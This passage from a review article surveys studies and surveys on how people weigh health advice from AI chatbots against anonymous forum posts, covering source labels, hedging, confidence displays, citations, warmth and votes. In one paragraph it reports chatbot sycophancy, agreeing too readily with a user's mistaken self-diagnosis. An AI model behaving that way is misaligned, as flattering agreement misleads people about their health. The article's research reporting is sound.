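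The result may not carry over to clinical questions. The researchers removed posts about crises and self-harm, and advice about self-discipline rarely has a right answer that a rater could check. A warm, well-organized reply is probably better than a curt one for someone who keeps putting off work. But if someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, a curt, correct reply is better than a warm, incorrect one. The raters also weren't the people who had asked for help, and nobody followed up to see whether the advice worked.

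### Changing the text and the label together

If AI-written text raises credibility and the AI label lowers it, the net result depends on which effect is larger. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured both in one experiment, reported in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*. They took 75 health questions with answers by health professionals and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. Each of the 142 participants read six answers, either all by professionals or all by GPT-4. Three were labelled "Human Professionals" and three "Artificial Intelligence", regardless of who had written them. Participants did not know that the labels could be false. They rated their trust in each answer on 13 items, and the averages out of 5 were as follows.

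| True author | Labelled as human professionals | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Text by GPT-4 scored about 0.08 points higher than text by professionals when averaged over the two labels. The AI label lowered scores by about 0.22 points when averaged over the two kinds of text. When the labels were accurate, text by professionals scored 4.01 and text by GPT-4 scored 3.87. Readers most trusted AI-written text that they attributed to a human, but it did not score significantly higher than text that professionals had really written.

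The evidence is better for the label effect than for the text effect. Each participant saw both labels, which makes differences easier to detect, but read only one kind of text. Sun and colleagues report a p-value of .024 for the text effect, but judging by the published averages and standard deviations, two groups of about 70 people could easily differ by 0.08 points by chance. They report that a second study, in which 40 people read both kinds of text in a laboratory, supported the survey's findings.

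The text effect was larger in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,455 respondents rated replies to the kind of messages patients send their clinicians online. They were more satisfied with replies written by AI than with those written by a human, by 0.30 points out of 5. But satisfaction was lower when the researchers disclosed an AI author than when they disclosed a human one. Satisfaction was above 75% whoever the author was, so the choice of author made a modest difference.

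An experiment by Shekar and colleagues suggests that a label does not help every text equally. They told participants that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The labels generally made little difference, but people trusted the AI's high-accuracy answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not significantly increase trust in the low-accuracy answers. This is weak evidence that readers noticed something wrong with the poorer answers, because there were only about 33 people per label. Sun and colleagues could not test the idea because they had removed harmful content from the AI's texts.

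Sun and colleagues also asked participants why they trusted one source or the other. Some trusted professionals because they had studied medicine, treated real patients and had a professional duty not to mislead. Others liked AI because it could draw on more research than any one person and used simpler words. The arguments for AI apply just as well when the alternative is an anonymous forum post, but most of the arguments for professionals don't apply to the forum writer, who may have no training and risks nothing by being wrong.

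### Recognizing AI posts in health communities

Forum readers may have to guess who or what wrote an answer. In one of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, as expected by chance. They were about equally confident in their right and wrong guesses.

Shulman and colleagues tested people who might be expected to do better. Around half of their 252 UK participants either had the condition being discussed, diabetes or back pain, or lived with someone who did. The human replies came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit community whose moderators verify the credentials of its medical professionals. The chatbot replies came from GPT-3.5, which was told to answer as a doctor replying on a forum. The researchers removed disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", as someone would if they were passing off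 a chatbot's answer as their own.

Each participant judged three replies, so guessing would give an average of 1.5 right. Those who read about back pain averaged 2.02, and those who read about diabetes averaged 1.42. Neither experience nor training helped, although the training used examples annotated to show redundant wording and phrases repeated from the question.

The difference between the diabetes and back-pain results seems to come from what readers took as signs of a human. When participants explained their judgements of the AI's replies, they mentioned the presence of emotion 29 times for diabetes and once for back pain. They were also more likely to find the back-pain replies generic or overly formal, and one suggested making the text more human by cutting the "vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". Readers were looking for warmth and attention to the person, which a chatbot can supply.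 The study used only three questions per condition, so the difference may reflect those particular replies rather than the conditions themselves.

People recognized AI better than this in *When AI Gives Advice*, but they judged all eight replies together after reading them, so they could compare the chatbots' style with that of ordinary Reddit users. They still flagged about one in five human comments as AI. A forum reader who sees a single polished reply has less to compare it with, and verified doctors may write more like a chatbot than most forum users do.

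Genuine posts could also lose readers' trust if readers mistakenly suspect that AI wrote them. Shulman and colleagues cite research on an online marketplace, where people distrusted profiles they thought AI had written, but only when AI-written and human-written profiles appeared side by side. Many forums probably now contain a similar mix. If the same happens there, readers will distrust some human writers, especially those who write formally, but not warmer AI-written posts.

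### Opening a chatbot or a forum knowingly

People who use ChatGPT read AI-written text and know that an AI wrote it, while people who use a forum read mostly human-written text and assume that strangers wrote it. The ChatGPT users will find the advice more credible if the AI-written text raises credibility more than the AI label lowers it.

When chatbot advice is compared with a health professional's, the source label seems to matter more than the text. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of the chatbot's text was less than half the size of the penalty for the chatbot label. Compared with an anonymous forum post, the label penalty should be smaller because a stranger has no credentials, although the experiment on conspiracy beliefs suggests that it will not disappear if readers picture a real person. The text advantage should be larger because the typical forum post is less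 polished than an answer that a professional wrote for publication.

Given these two effects, chatbots should do better against forums in everyday use than in the three-format experiment, which used matched texts. A text advantage as large as the 0.30 points in Cavalier and colleagues' study would cancel the forum's 0.28-point lead on false claims in that experiment, while one as small as the 0.08 points in Sun and colleagues' study would leave most of it. This comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but it suggests that the difference between a chatbot and a forum is small, and that the quality of the particular post could determine which one people give more weight.

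Outside experiments, people also choose which source to open instead of being assigned one. Among Sun and colleagues' participants who read GPT-4's answers, those more inclined to trust technology in general also put more trust in the answers labelled as AI (a correlation of 0.50). Such people are probably more likely to use a chatbot, so the AI label may reduce trust less among actual chatbot users than it does in an experiment. Experience with AI may not be the reason, though, because Landrum and colleagues found that people with more of it gave higher ratings to the human nurse as well.

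If somebody pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum without saying where it came from, readers may trust it more than they would have in the chat window, even if it is wrong. The answer keeps any advantage its text has but loses the AI label, and Sun and colleagues' participants trusted that combination most.

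## Fluency, personalization, apparent neutrality and other cues

Cues include a username, a vote count, a chat window, an AI label, and the length and tone of the text. Researchers can measure how much a cue affects the weight people give the advice by changing only that cue.

A cue can make an answer more believable without indicating whether it is accurate. If readers believe long answers more than short ones regardless of accuracy, length doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and they would do better to ignore it.

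### Length and ease of reading

Fluent text is easy to take in, and readers may mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true. Readers may also give a long answer more weight because it suggests that the writer knows a lot.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of explanation length using exam and trivia questions, not health questions. They had language models explain their answers in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The 179 participants in this part of the study estimated the chance that each answer was right.

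Longer explanations raised those estimates. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and above 100 for short explanations against bare answers. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times more probable if there is a real difference than if there is none.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer, a participant would have rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, compared with 50% by guessing. Long explanations also contain more arguments, so this isn't a pure test of length, but useful arguments should have helped people tell the answers apart.

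*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which is also not about health, has a more mixed result. People's average confidence in their wrong judgements rose from 3.46 to 3.90 with the fullest explanations. But confidence became a slightly better guide to accuracy than at baseline, when people were less often right the more confident they felt.

The nearest result on health and well-being comes from the improved Reddit comments in *When AI Gives Advice*, where the longest version ranked first. There is less evidence that ease of reading matters on its own. In the financial experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, participants found the forum style easier to read than the AI style but did not trust it more.

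### Confident wording

A person's confidence is often useful information. A patient who hears "I'm not sure" from a pharmacist has a reason to ask someone else. Confident wording could also make people more likely to believe a chatbot, but the wording is only useful information if the chatbot hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

The largest effects come from outside health. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". They relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52%, though the first doesn't seem more reassuring.

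The effect was much smaller when people answered medical questions and could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers, half of them wrong, from a supposed AI search engine. In two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

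| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half the answers hedged, first person | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half the answers hedged, impersonal | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(For people without the AI, agreement means that they happened to give the same answer as the AI.)

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance. Random hedges likely helped because they led people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group reported more internet searching on questions with a hedged answer, and people who check will reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

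The bottom row of the table shows that people with no AI were right more often than people who saw its unhedged answers. About 93% of those without the AI searched the internet, against 19% of those with it. The experiment is weak evidence of how much harm current chatbots do, because its AI was artificially set up to be wrong half the time. But it shows how readily people stop searching once they have a confident answer.

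When people cannot check statements for themselves, hedges need to mark the ones that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this on a task unrelated to health. When the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged all the wrong statements and no others, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%. When they instead placed hedges based on the AI system's own uncertainty, they hedged 29 wrong statements but also 13 right ones, and people were no better at telling right from wrong than without hedges.

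The probabilities that language models assign to their answers give some indication of whether those answers are right, but users never see them. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with about 59 to 60% for the readers' estimates. Readers distinguished right from wrong answers better when the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's probability. This improvement came from a reanalysis rather than a test of a working chatbot, and the models were from 2024 or earlier.

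Like a chatbot, a stranger on a forum can sound certain and be wrong, but other replies in the thread may contradict the post.

### Confidence labels and highlighted words

Some designers have tried showing confidence outside the text, as a label or a percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues ran by far the largest experiment on this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

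Participants rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low one, although the researchers had assigned the indicators regardless of whether the answer was correct. Actual correctness made about the same difference, with right answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

People trusted the medical answers less (3.60) than the gardening answers (3.73) or the mathematical ones (3.75), but both differences were small, at roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. They showed no sign of being better at spotting wrong medical answers, because the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly between topics.

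Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer mattered. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points among people who learned the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 among those who learned it was right. This resembles algorithm aversion and suggests that feedback, when people can get it, affects trust far more than any label.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested colored highlighting with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read AI-generated search results on nine topics, including how often adults need vaccines. Orange marked passages where the AI had low confidence, and some participants also saw green for high confidence. Both versions reduced trust, though the one with green reduced it less. Highlighting also reduced trust on the vaccine question alone. One explanation is that any mention of confidence reminds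 readers that the AI could be wrong.

Highlighting individual words had the opposite effect in Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw a darker red behind the words the model was less certain of, and they agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

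The two results are compatible if highlighting makes an AI seem both less trustworthy and candid about its limits. Someone who sees three doubtful words in red may assume that the rest is safe. But Li and Aral measured ratings, while Villavicencio and colleagues measured answers, so the difference may just be another case where people's stated trust doesn't match their reliance.

### Fit, warmth and agreement

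A chatbot's answer can feel personal because it is warm, agrees with what the user already thinks, or fits the facts the user supplied, but only the last is a good reason to give the answer more weight.

Suppose a man with kidney disease asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. An answer that takes the kidney disease into account is more useful than a general page about back pain. An answer that opens with "since you have kidney disease" but then gives only general advice is no more useful than that page, though it may feel as personal as the first answer. To isolate the effect of that feeling, an experimenter would give everyone the same recommendation and vary only whether the answer mentions their details.

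The comparison with Reddit comments in *When AI Gives Advice* cannot isolate the effect of personalization, because the better-tailored replies were also clearer, more supportive and longer. Forum writers can tailor advice too. They can ask a man with kidney problems how bad his kidneys are, though he may wait hours for the question.

Warmth could make advice more believable by making the adviser seem well-meaning, which is one of the two parts of source credibility. It could also make readers less critical. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with different voices on ASHAs, the community health workers who serve Indian villages. A friendly voice reassured the workers as a colleague's agreement would, and when they already knew the answer to a question, they went along with the chatbot without much thought.

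Workers judged advice better when the chatbot wrote in the official style of the health department. On the easier questions, they trusted 90.5% of its correct advice and followed only 9.1% of its incorrect advice. On the more ambiguous questions, the figures were 88.9% and 7.1%. The unfamiliar style made them pause, and one worker said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared".

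The workers could compare the advice with their training, but a patient unsure about drug interactions may have nothing to compare it with, so an official voice might persuade that patient more. The effect could also wear off as the style becomes familiar.

Agreement has a clearer effect on belief, as Landrum and colleagues found when they compared intuitive with counterintuitive advice. People may also expect a certain kind of answer from a consultation. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. More educated participants tended to prefer Verity and less educated ones Max, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations. Some participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value, and many judged a chatbot by whether it talked like their own doctor.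 The two chatbots differed in several ways at once, so the study shows how people choose but can't isolate the effect of any one cue.

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends on whether the reader was already right. Misleading agreement is a particular risk with chatbots. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user, among their documented faults. A chatbot asked to confirm that a rash is only dry skin may do so even if the user is wrong. Forum users may also agree, especially on a forum devoted to a particular remedy, but the reader cannot count on all of them to agree.

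### Apparent neutrality

The machine heuristic predicts that a chatbot will gain from seeming neutral. The argument has three steps:

1. People assume that a computer has no feelings or interests that could bias its answers.
2. They therefore see a chatbot as more objective than a human adviser.
3. They trust an adviser more, and find its claims more credible, when they see it as objective.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested this argument in *AI talking science*, using advice about sunscreen. In their larger experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 participants in Germany imagined a friend who wanted to know whether to buy sunscreen containing nanoparticles (extremely small particles). They all read the same accurate information, which ended by recommending the sunscreen. The information came from a chatbot called ChatAI for some participants and from a professor on a service called Science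 Chat for others.

The second step failed, as participants saw the scientist as more objective than the chatbot. They also rated the scientist higher on trustworthiness (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and on the credibility of the information (5.38 against 4.96), gaps of about a half and a third of a standard deviation, respectively. Landrum and colleagues also found no sign that people thought AI advice was less biased than a nurse's.

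The evidence for the third step was stronger. People who saw the source as more objective also trusted it much more, with a standardized coefficient of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. A coefficient that high is a little suspicious. Participants rated objectivity, trustworthiness and credibility in the same questionnaire after reading the text, so all three ratings may partly reflect one general impression. The experiment also did not vary perceived objectivity on its own to test whether trust changed as a result.

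It is hard for a chatbot to seem more trustworthy than a professor, but the heuristic might still lead people to trust a chatbot more than a stranger who could be selling something. The flu-vaccine experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this idea only a little, since participants found the chatbot more credible than an unspecified source but did not believe its claims more.

Li and Aral compared AI-generated search results with the same information presented as ordinary search results. People trusted the AI version less on average, but this finding is less secure than the others because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral rechecked their results with a different method. The difference was not significant for the vaccine question. Because a search engine is also a machine, the comparison tests how people see generative AI rather than whether they trust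 computers more or less than people.

Greussing and colleagues also varied how the information appeared. Half the participants saw it all at once under headings, and half saw a chat that unfolded message by message with typing indicators. People rated the chat version as more objective, trustworthy and credible, whichever source it came from, although the researchers had expected it to seem more human and therefore less objective. The chat format raised perceived objectivity about as much as attributing the information to the scientist did.

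This is one of the few results that favor a chatbot's interface over a forum's. A chatbot's answer appears as the user watches, while a forum thread is usually already there. The researchers suggest that a quick reply leaves less time to invent something misleading, which is sensible for a person but doesn't apply to a chatbot. The two versions differed in timing as well as layout, so the result doesn't show that headings are useless. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used screenshots, so their chatbot would not have had any advantage from showing its answer as it was written.

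### Warnings

In Greussing and colleagues' other experiment, with 508 people in October 2023, a warning about ChatAI's sources had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility. Half the participants read that its data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. Perceived objectivity fell slightly, by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. If apparent neutrality makes people trust chatbots, the warning should have reduced that trust.

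More than half the participants (55%) failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them changed the result little, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Participants found the information more credible if they already approved of nanoparticles in sunscreen or liked chatbots. On the researchers' measure of effect size, these relationships were about five and eight times as strong, respectively, as the effect of the warning.

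Longer, more specific warnings can work. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 384 of the 500 participants first read a series of cards, each explaining one risk of chatbots and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. They had to wait five seconds before rating how important each card was. The other 116 saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. All 500 then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

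People who had seen the cards trusted chatbots less for health information (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13). The drop was larger when the cards described risks specific to health. Adding an explanation of how language models produce these errors made no clear difference (p = .071). The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for company when they were lonely.

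Participants had just spent several minutes reading about chatbots' faults, so some may have given low ratings because they thought these were expected. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 for people who saw only the notice. Because the study measured trust in chatbots generally, it is unclear whether people became more doubtful of wrong answers in particular or of all answers, which would make the cards much less useful.

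The cards reduced trust more in participants who understood language models less. These participants probably needed the cards most, because among people who saw only the notice, those who understood the models less trusted them more.

### Citations

A reference could make readers more likely to believe a claim in two ways. They can check the source and find that it supports the claim, which is a good reason to believe it. Or they can see the reference and assume, without checking, that the source supports the claim, in which case a made-up reference works just as well.

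In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw search results relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number.

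People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, but five citations did not raise ratings more than one did. The effect was small, as the published statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also counted ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

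Participants checked the citations in only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but this may be because readers who already doubted an answer were more likely to check. Overall, participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which is puzzling because nobody could tell the difference without checking. Either the few who checked lowered the average a lot, or the two groups differed by chance.

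Li and Aral gave valid references with some AI search results and broken or invented ones with others. Both kinds increased trust by about the same amount, and people with less education were more affected than people with a college degree. However, the increase was not significant for the vaccine question or for one about whether universal healthcare would improve health. Much of the overall effect came from questions on topics such as inflation and jobs, so it is unclear how much references increase trust in health answers.

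In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, answers with source icons had the highest average rating for perceived accuracy (3.79 out of 5), but it was not significantly higher than the ratings for other versions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes wider evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support the claim only weakly.

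People may also overestimate how much checking they do. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they used their own reading of the linked sources for about 64 to 72% of their answers, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

Forum writers can post links too, and the same problem arises if nobody opens them. But another reader of the thread may open one and complain that it doesn't support the claim.

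### Profession, tone and votes on a forum

An anonymous writer can claim any profession. Readers may believe the claim because lying about it seems unlikely, or because they have little other information. A stated profession can make readers trust the advice more by suggesting knowledge, or less by suggesting an ulterior motive.

König and Jucks (2020), in *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, tested profession and tone together. They had 242 German university students read a forum post by a mother who asked whether a drug worked for her son's attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and a reply from a man who said that it did. In one version he worked at a university's pharmacological institute, and in the other for a pharmaceutical lobbying organization. He described a study supporting the drug either neutrally or with words such as "magnificent",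 "brilliantly" and "first-class".

The praise lowered the message's credibility. Readers rated it 3.24 out of 7 on average with the enthusiastic words and 3.75 without them, a difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations. They also found the enthusiastic writer more manipulative, less honest and less well-meaning, but not significantly less expert. They seem to have taken the adjectives as a sign of salesmanship.

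Although readers gave the enthusiastic post a poor rating, they agreed with its conclusion just as much as readers of the neutral post did. When asked whether the drug was effective, they averaged 3.95, compared with 3.80 for readers of the neutral post, a difference that could easily be chance.

The writer's employer had no significant effect on any measure. The message's average credibility was 3.62 when the writer was a scientist and 3.36 when he was a lobbyist (p = .09). The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.57 for this difference, so employer could matter as much as the enthusiastic words did. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of profession, because both men had worked in pharmacology for years. It compared two people who seemed knowledgeable but had different motives.

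Profession does seem to matter when the gap in expertise is larger. König and Jucks cite a study in which readers found unfamiliar health information more credible from an HIV specialist than from a high school freshman. A physician's name had a smaller effect in the leg-cramp experiment by Claggett and colleagues. A poster's stated profession, if true, is probably one of the better guides to accuracy on a forum. Most readers can't check it, but some communities, such as r/AskDocs, check it for them.

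König and Jucks also cite evidence that an aggressive tone makes health advice less credible. Forum writers are more likely than chatbots to insult someone or rave about a supplement, so tone may make forum posts somewhat less credible. It would be useful to know whether calling a study "outstanding" hurts a chatbot's credibility as much as a forum writer's, since people may be less likely to suspect a chatbot of earning a commission.

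Votes on forum posts summarize what other readers thought. Li and Aral tested a similar cue by showing people AI search results with an invented share of users who had found the answer helpful. The share was between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. People trusted answers with low shares less than those with high shares, including on the vaccine question. These ratings appeared on AI answers, so the effect could differ on a forum thread, where readers can see whether a score comes from five people or five thousand.

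Votes are a useful guide if the voters know the answer or have tried the advice and can tell whether it worked. Most people voting on a home remedy for back pain won't meet either condition. They may have voted for the post because it was funny or kind, or because it matched what they already believed. Readers who rely on the votes may then just be relying on earlier readers' reactions to the other cues.

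Similarity to the reader and first-hand experience are cues that a chatbot can imitate but cannot honestly claim. Wang and colleagues found a close link between similarity and how highly people rated cancer advice, but they did not vary similarity independently of the post's other features. First-hand experience is real evidence about some things. Someone who has taken a drug can describe the nausea and how long it lasted, but is much less able to tell whether the drug caused it or whether the next person will have the same reaction.

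### Which source has each cue

The table covers typical chatbots and forums. Its last column is about whether a reader who relied on each cue would believe more true claims than false ones.

| Cue | Chatbot | Anonymous forum post | Effect on belief or trust | Does it track accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually | Varies | Raises it, outside health | Not in the experiment that tested it |
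| Confident wording | Usually | Varies | Raises it | Only if hedges fall on doubtful claims |
| Fit to the reader's situation | Often | If the writer reads carefully | Not isolated | Yes, if the details change the advice |
| Warmth | Often | Varies | Can make agreement quicker | No clear link |
| Agreement with the reader | Often | Varies between replies | Raises it | Only if the reader was right |
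| Apparent neutrality | Less than a scientist | Unclear | Linked to higher trust | Weakly, since an unbiased adviser can be wrong |
| Live chat display | Yes | Rarely | Raises it | No |
| Citations | Often | Sometimes | Small rise, unclear for health | Yes, if someone checks them |
| Claimed profession | No | Sometimes | Modest rise for a physician | Yes, if the claim is true |
| Enthusiastic praise | Not tested | Sometimes | Lowers credibility but not agreement | Unclear |
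| Votes | Rarely | Usually | High approval beats low approval | Depends on what voters know |
| First-hand experience | No | Often | Not isolated | For what happened, less so for why |

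## What people say they use and trust

A growing share of Americans ask chatbots about their health, and most of those who do say they trust the answers. The most detailed recent figures, from Pew Research Center and the health policy research organization KFF (2026), don't show whether people trust chatbots more than anonymous forum posts, because neither organization reports ratings of anonymous forums. The nearest comparison is with "people who have a similar health issue as you", whom respondents rated as slightly more accurate than chatbots.

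### How many people ask chatbots about health

*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,111 adults. KFF polled 1,343 adults in one survey and 2,480 in a later one (KFF, 2026). All three samples represent US adults, but the questions differed.

| Survey | Question | Chatbots | Social media | Health professionals |
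|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | How often do you get health information from this source? (at least sometimes) | 22% | 36% | 85% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | Have you sought health information or advice from it in the past year? | 32% | About the same | 80% |
| KFF, May 2026 | How often do you use it to find health information and advice? (at least monthly) | 29% | 31% | Not asked |

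Differences in question wording probably explain much of the variation in the chatbot column. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash once last spring would count in KFF's first survey but might well have answered "rarely" in Pew's, as 18% of people did. The best evidence of growth is KFF's monthly figure, which was 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use rose most among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

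Younger people use chatbots more. In the Pew survey, 32% of adults under 30 got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was wider for social media, at 52% compared with 21%.

A survey can also miss people who read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. In KFF's first survey, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information, and KFF notes that many search engines now provide AI-generated summaries. People who read these summaries might not say they had used AI.

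None of this ranks the sources by trust. Social media feeds show people health posts they didn't look for, so a person can get health information there often and believe little of it.

### Chatbots and people with the same health problem

Pew also asked people what they thought of the information they got. The accuracy question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) was "how accurate is the health information you get from each of the following?" People rated only the sources they used, and each question went to about half the sample. In the table, "highly" combines "extremely" and "very", and "inaccurate" combines "not too accurate" and "not at all accurate".

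| Source | Highly accurate | Inaccurate | Highly convenient | Highly personalized | Highly easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 4% | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 9% | 59% | 10% | 42% |
| People with a similar health issue | 22% | 13% | 28% | 29% | 44% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 23% | 48% | 23% | 41% |
| Social media | 7% | 47% | 40% | 11% | 30% |

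The gap between 22% and 18% is barely larger than chance could produce in samples of this size. The gap in negative ratings is clearer. Among chatbot users, 23% called the information inaccurate, compared with 13% of those who got information from people with a similar health issue.

The comparison probably overstates how highly people regard chatbots. Nearly nine in ten people got at least some information from others with the same problem, but only about four in ten got any from chatbots. People who think chatbots are unreliable are less likely to use them, so many of them never gave a rating.

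In Pew's survey, "people who have a similar health issue" could include a sister or colleague whose identity and honesty the respondent knows well, so the category can't stand in for forum users. Social media can't either, because it includes posts by doctors, friends and government agencies, and Pew's examples were Facebook, X and Instagram rather than Reddit. An anonymous forum writer may share the reader's illness but is as hard to identify as many people on social media. Chatbots scored between these two categories, so the survey doesn't show whether they would score higher than a forum.

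Nearly half of chatbot users (47%) said the information was not too personalized or not personalized at all, which is surprising because chatbots can respond to whatever details a user supplies. The share was 63% among users aged 50 and over, compared with 27% among those under 30. Older people may tell chatbots less about themselves, or they may compare the answers with those of a doctor who has known them for years.

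Pew also asked what people want from those who give them health information. Relevant medical training was extremely or very important to 75%, and personal experience of the problem to 51%. A forum writer may have had the problem, but a chatbot has neither the training nor the experience. The question was about sources in general, though, and the same person may want training when choosing a drug and experience when wondering what an operation feels like.

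In its second survey, KFF asked people how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false. The share who were very or somewhat confident was 61% for social media, 56% for chatbots, 80% for doctors, and 77% for family and friends. KFF's published wording refers to the respondent's own ability to tell "what is (true) versus what is (false)", so the question doesn't measure trust in the source. Someone who thinks most health posts on social media are false may feel very confident about spotting the false ones.

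### Users and non-users

In its first survey, KFF asked whether people trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Among those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 18% of everyone else. Users made up 29% of adults, so about a third of all adults trusted AI for this purpose.

For mental health, the gap was almost as wide (62% versus 16%). For physical health, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

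People may trust chatbots more because they have had good experiences with them, or they may use chatbots because they already trusted them. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. In Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 45% of those who often got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. The figures for social media were 24% and 3%, so higher ratings from frequent users are not unique to chatbots.

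The pattern may also disappear when people judge a particular answer. It seemed to in the three-format experiment, where frequent chatbot users found the chatbot's texts no more credible than other readers did.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) describes a more recent Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. About a quarter of adults said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*. Nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, and about half found it really helpful. But finding information helpful is different from trusting it. Someone can find a plain explanation of a lab result helpful and still plan to check it with a doctor.

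### Speed, privacy and access to care

People often have reasons for using a chatbot that have little to do with whether they believe it. In KFF's first survey, users gave these as major reasons:

- They wanted information or support quickly (65%).
- They wanted to read up first and then decide if they needed an appointment (41%).
- They preferred to research health questions in private (36%).
- They had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider (28%).
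- They could not afford to see a provider (19%).
- They had no regular provider or could not get an appointment (18%).
- They thought the information was as reliable as a provider's (18%).

Users were more than three times as likely to cite speed as a major reason as they were to cite reliability. People might choose a chatbot's instant answer over a forum thread that could take hours to get replies, even if they thought the forum was more accurate.

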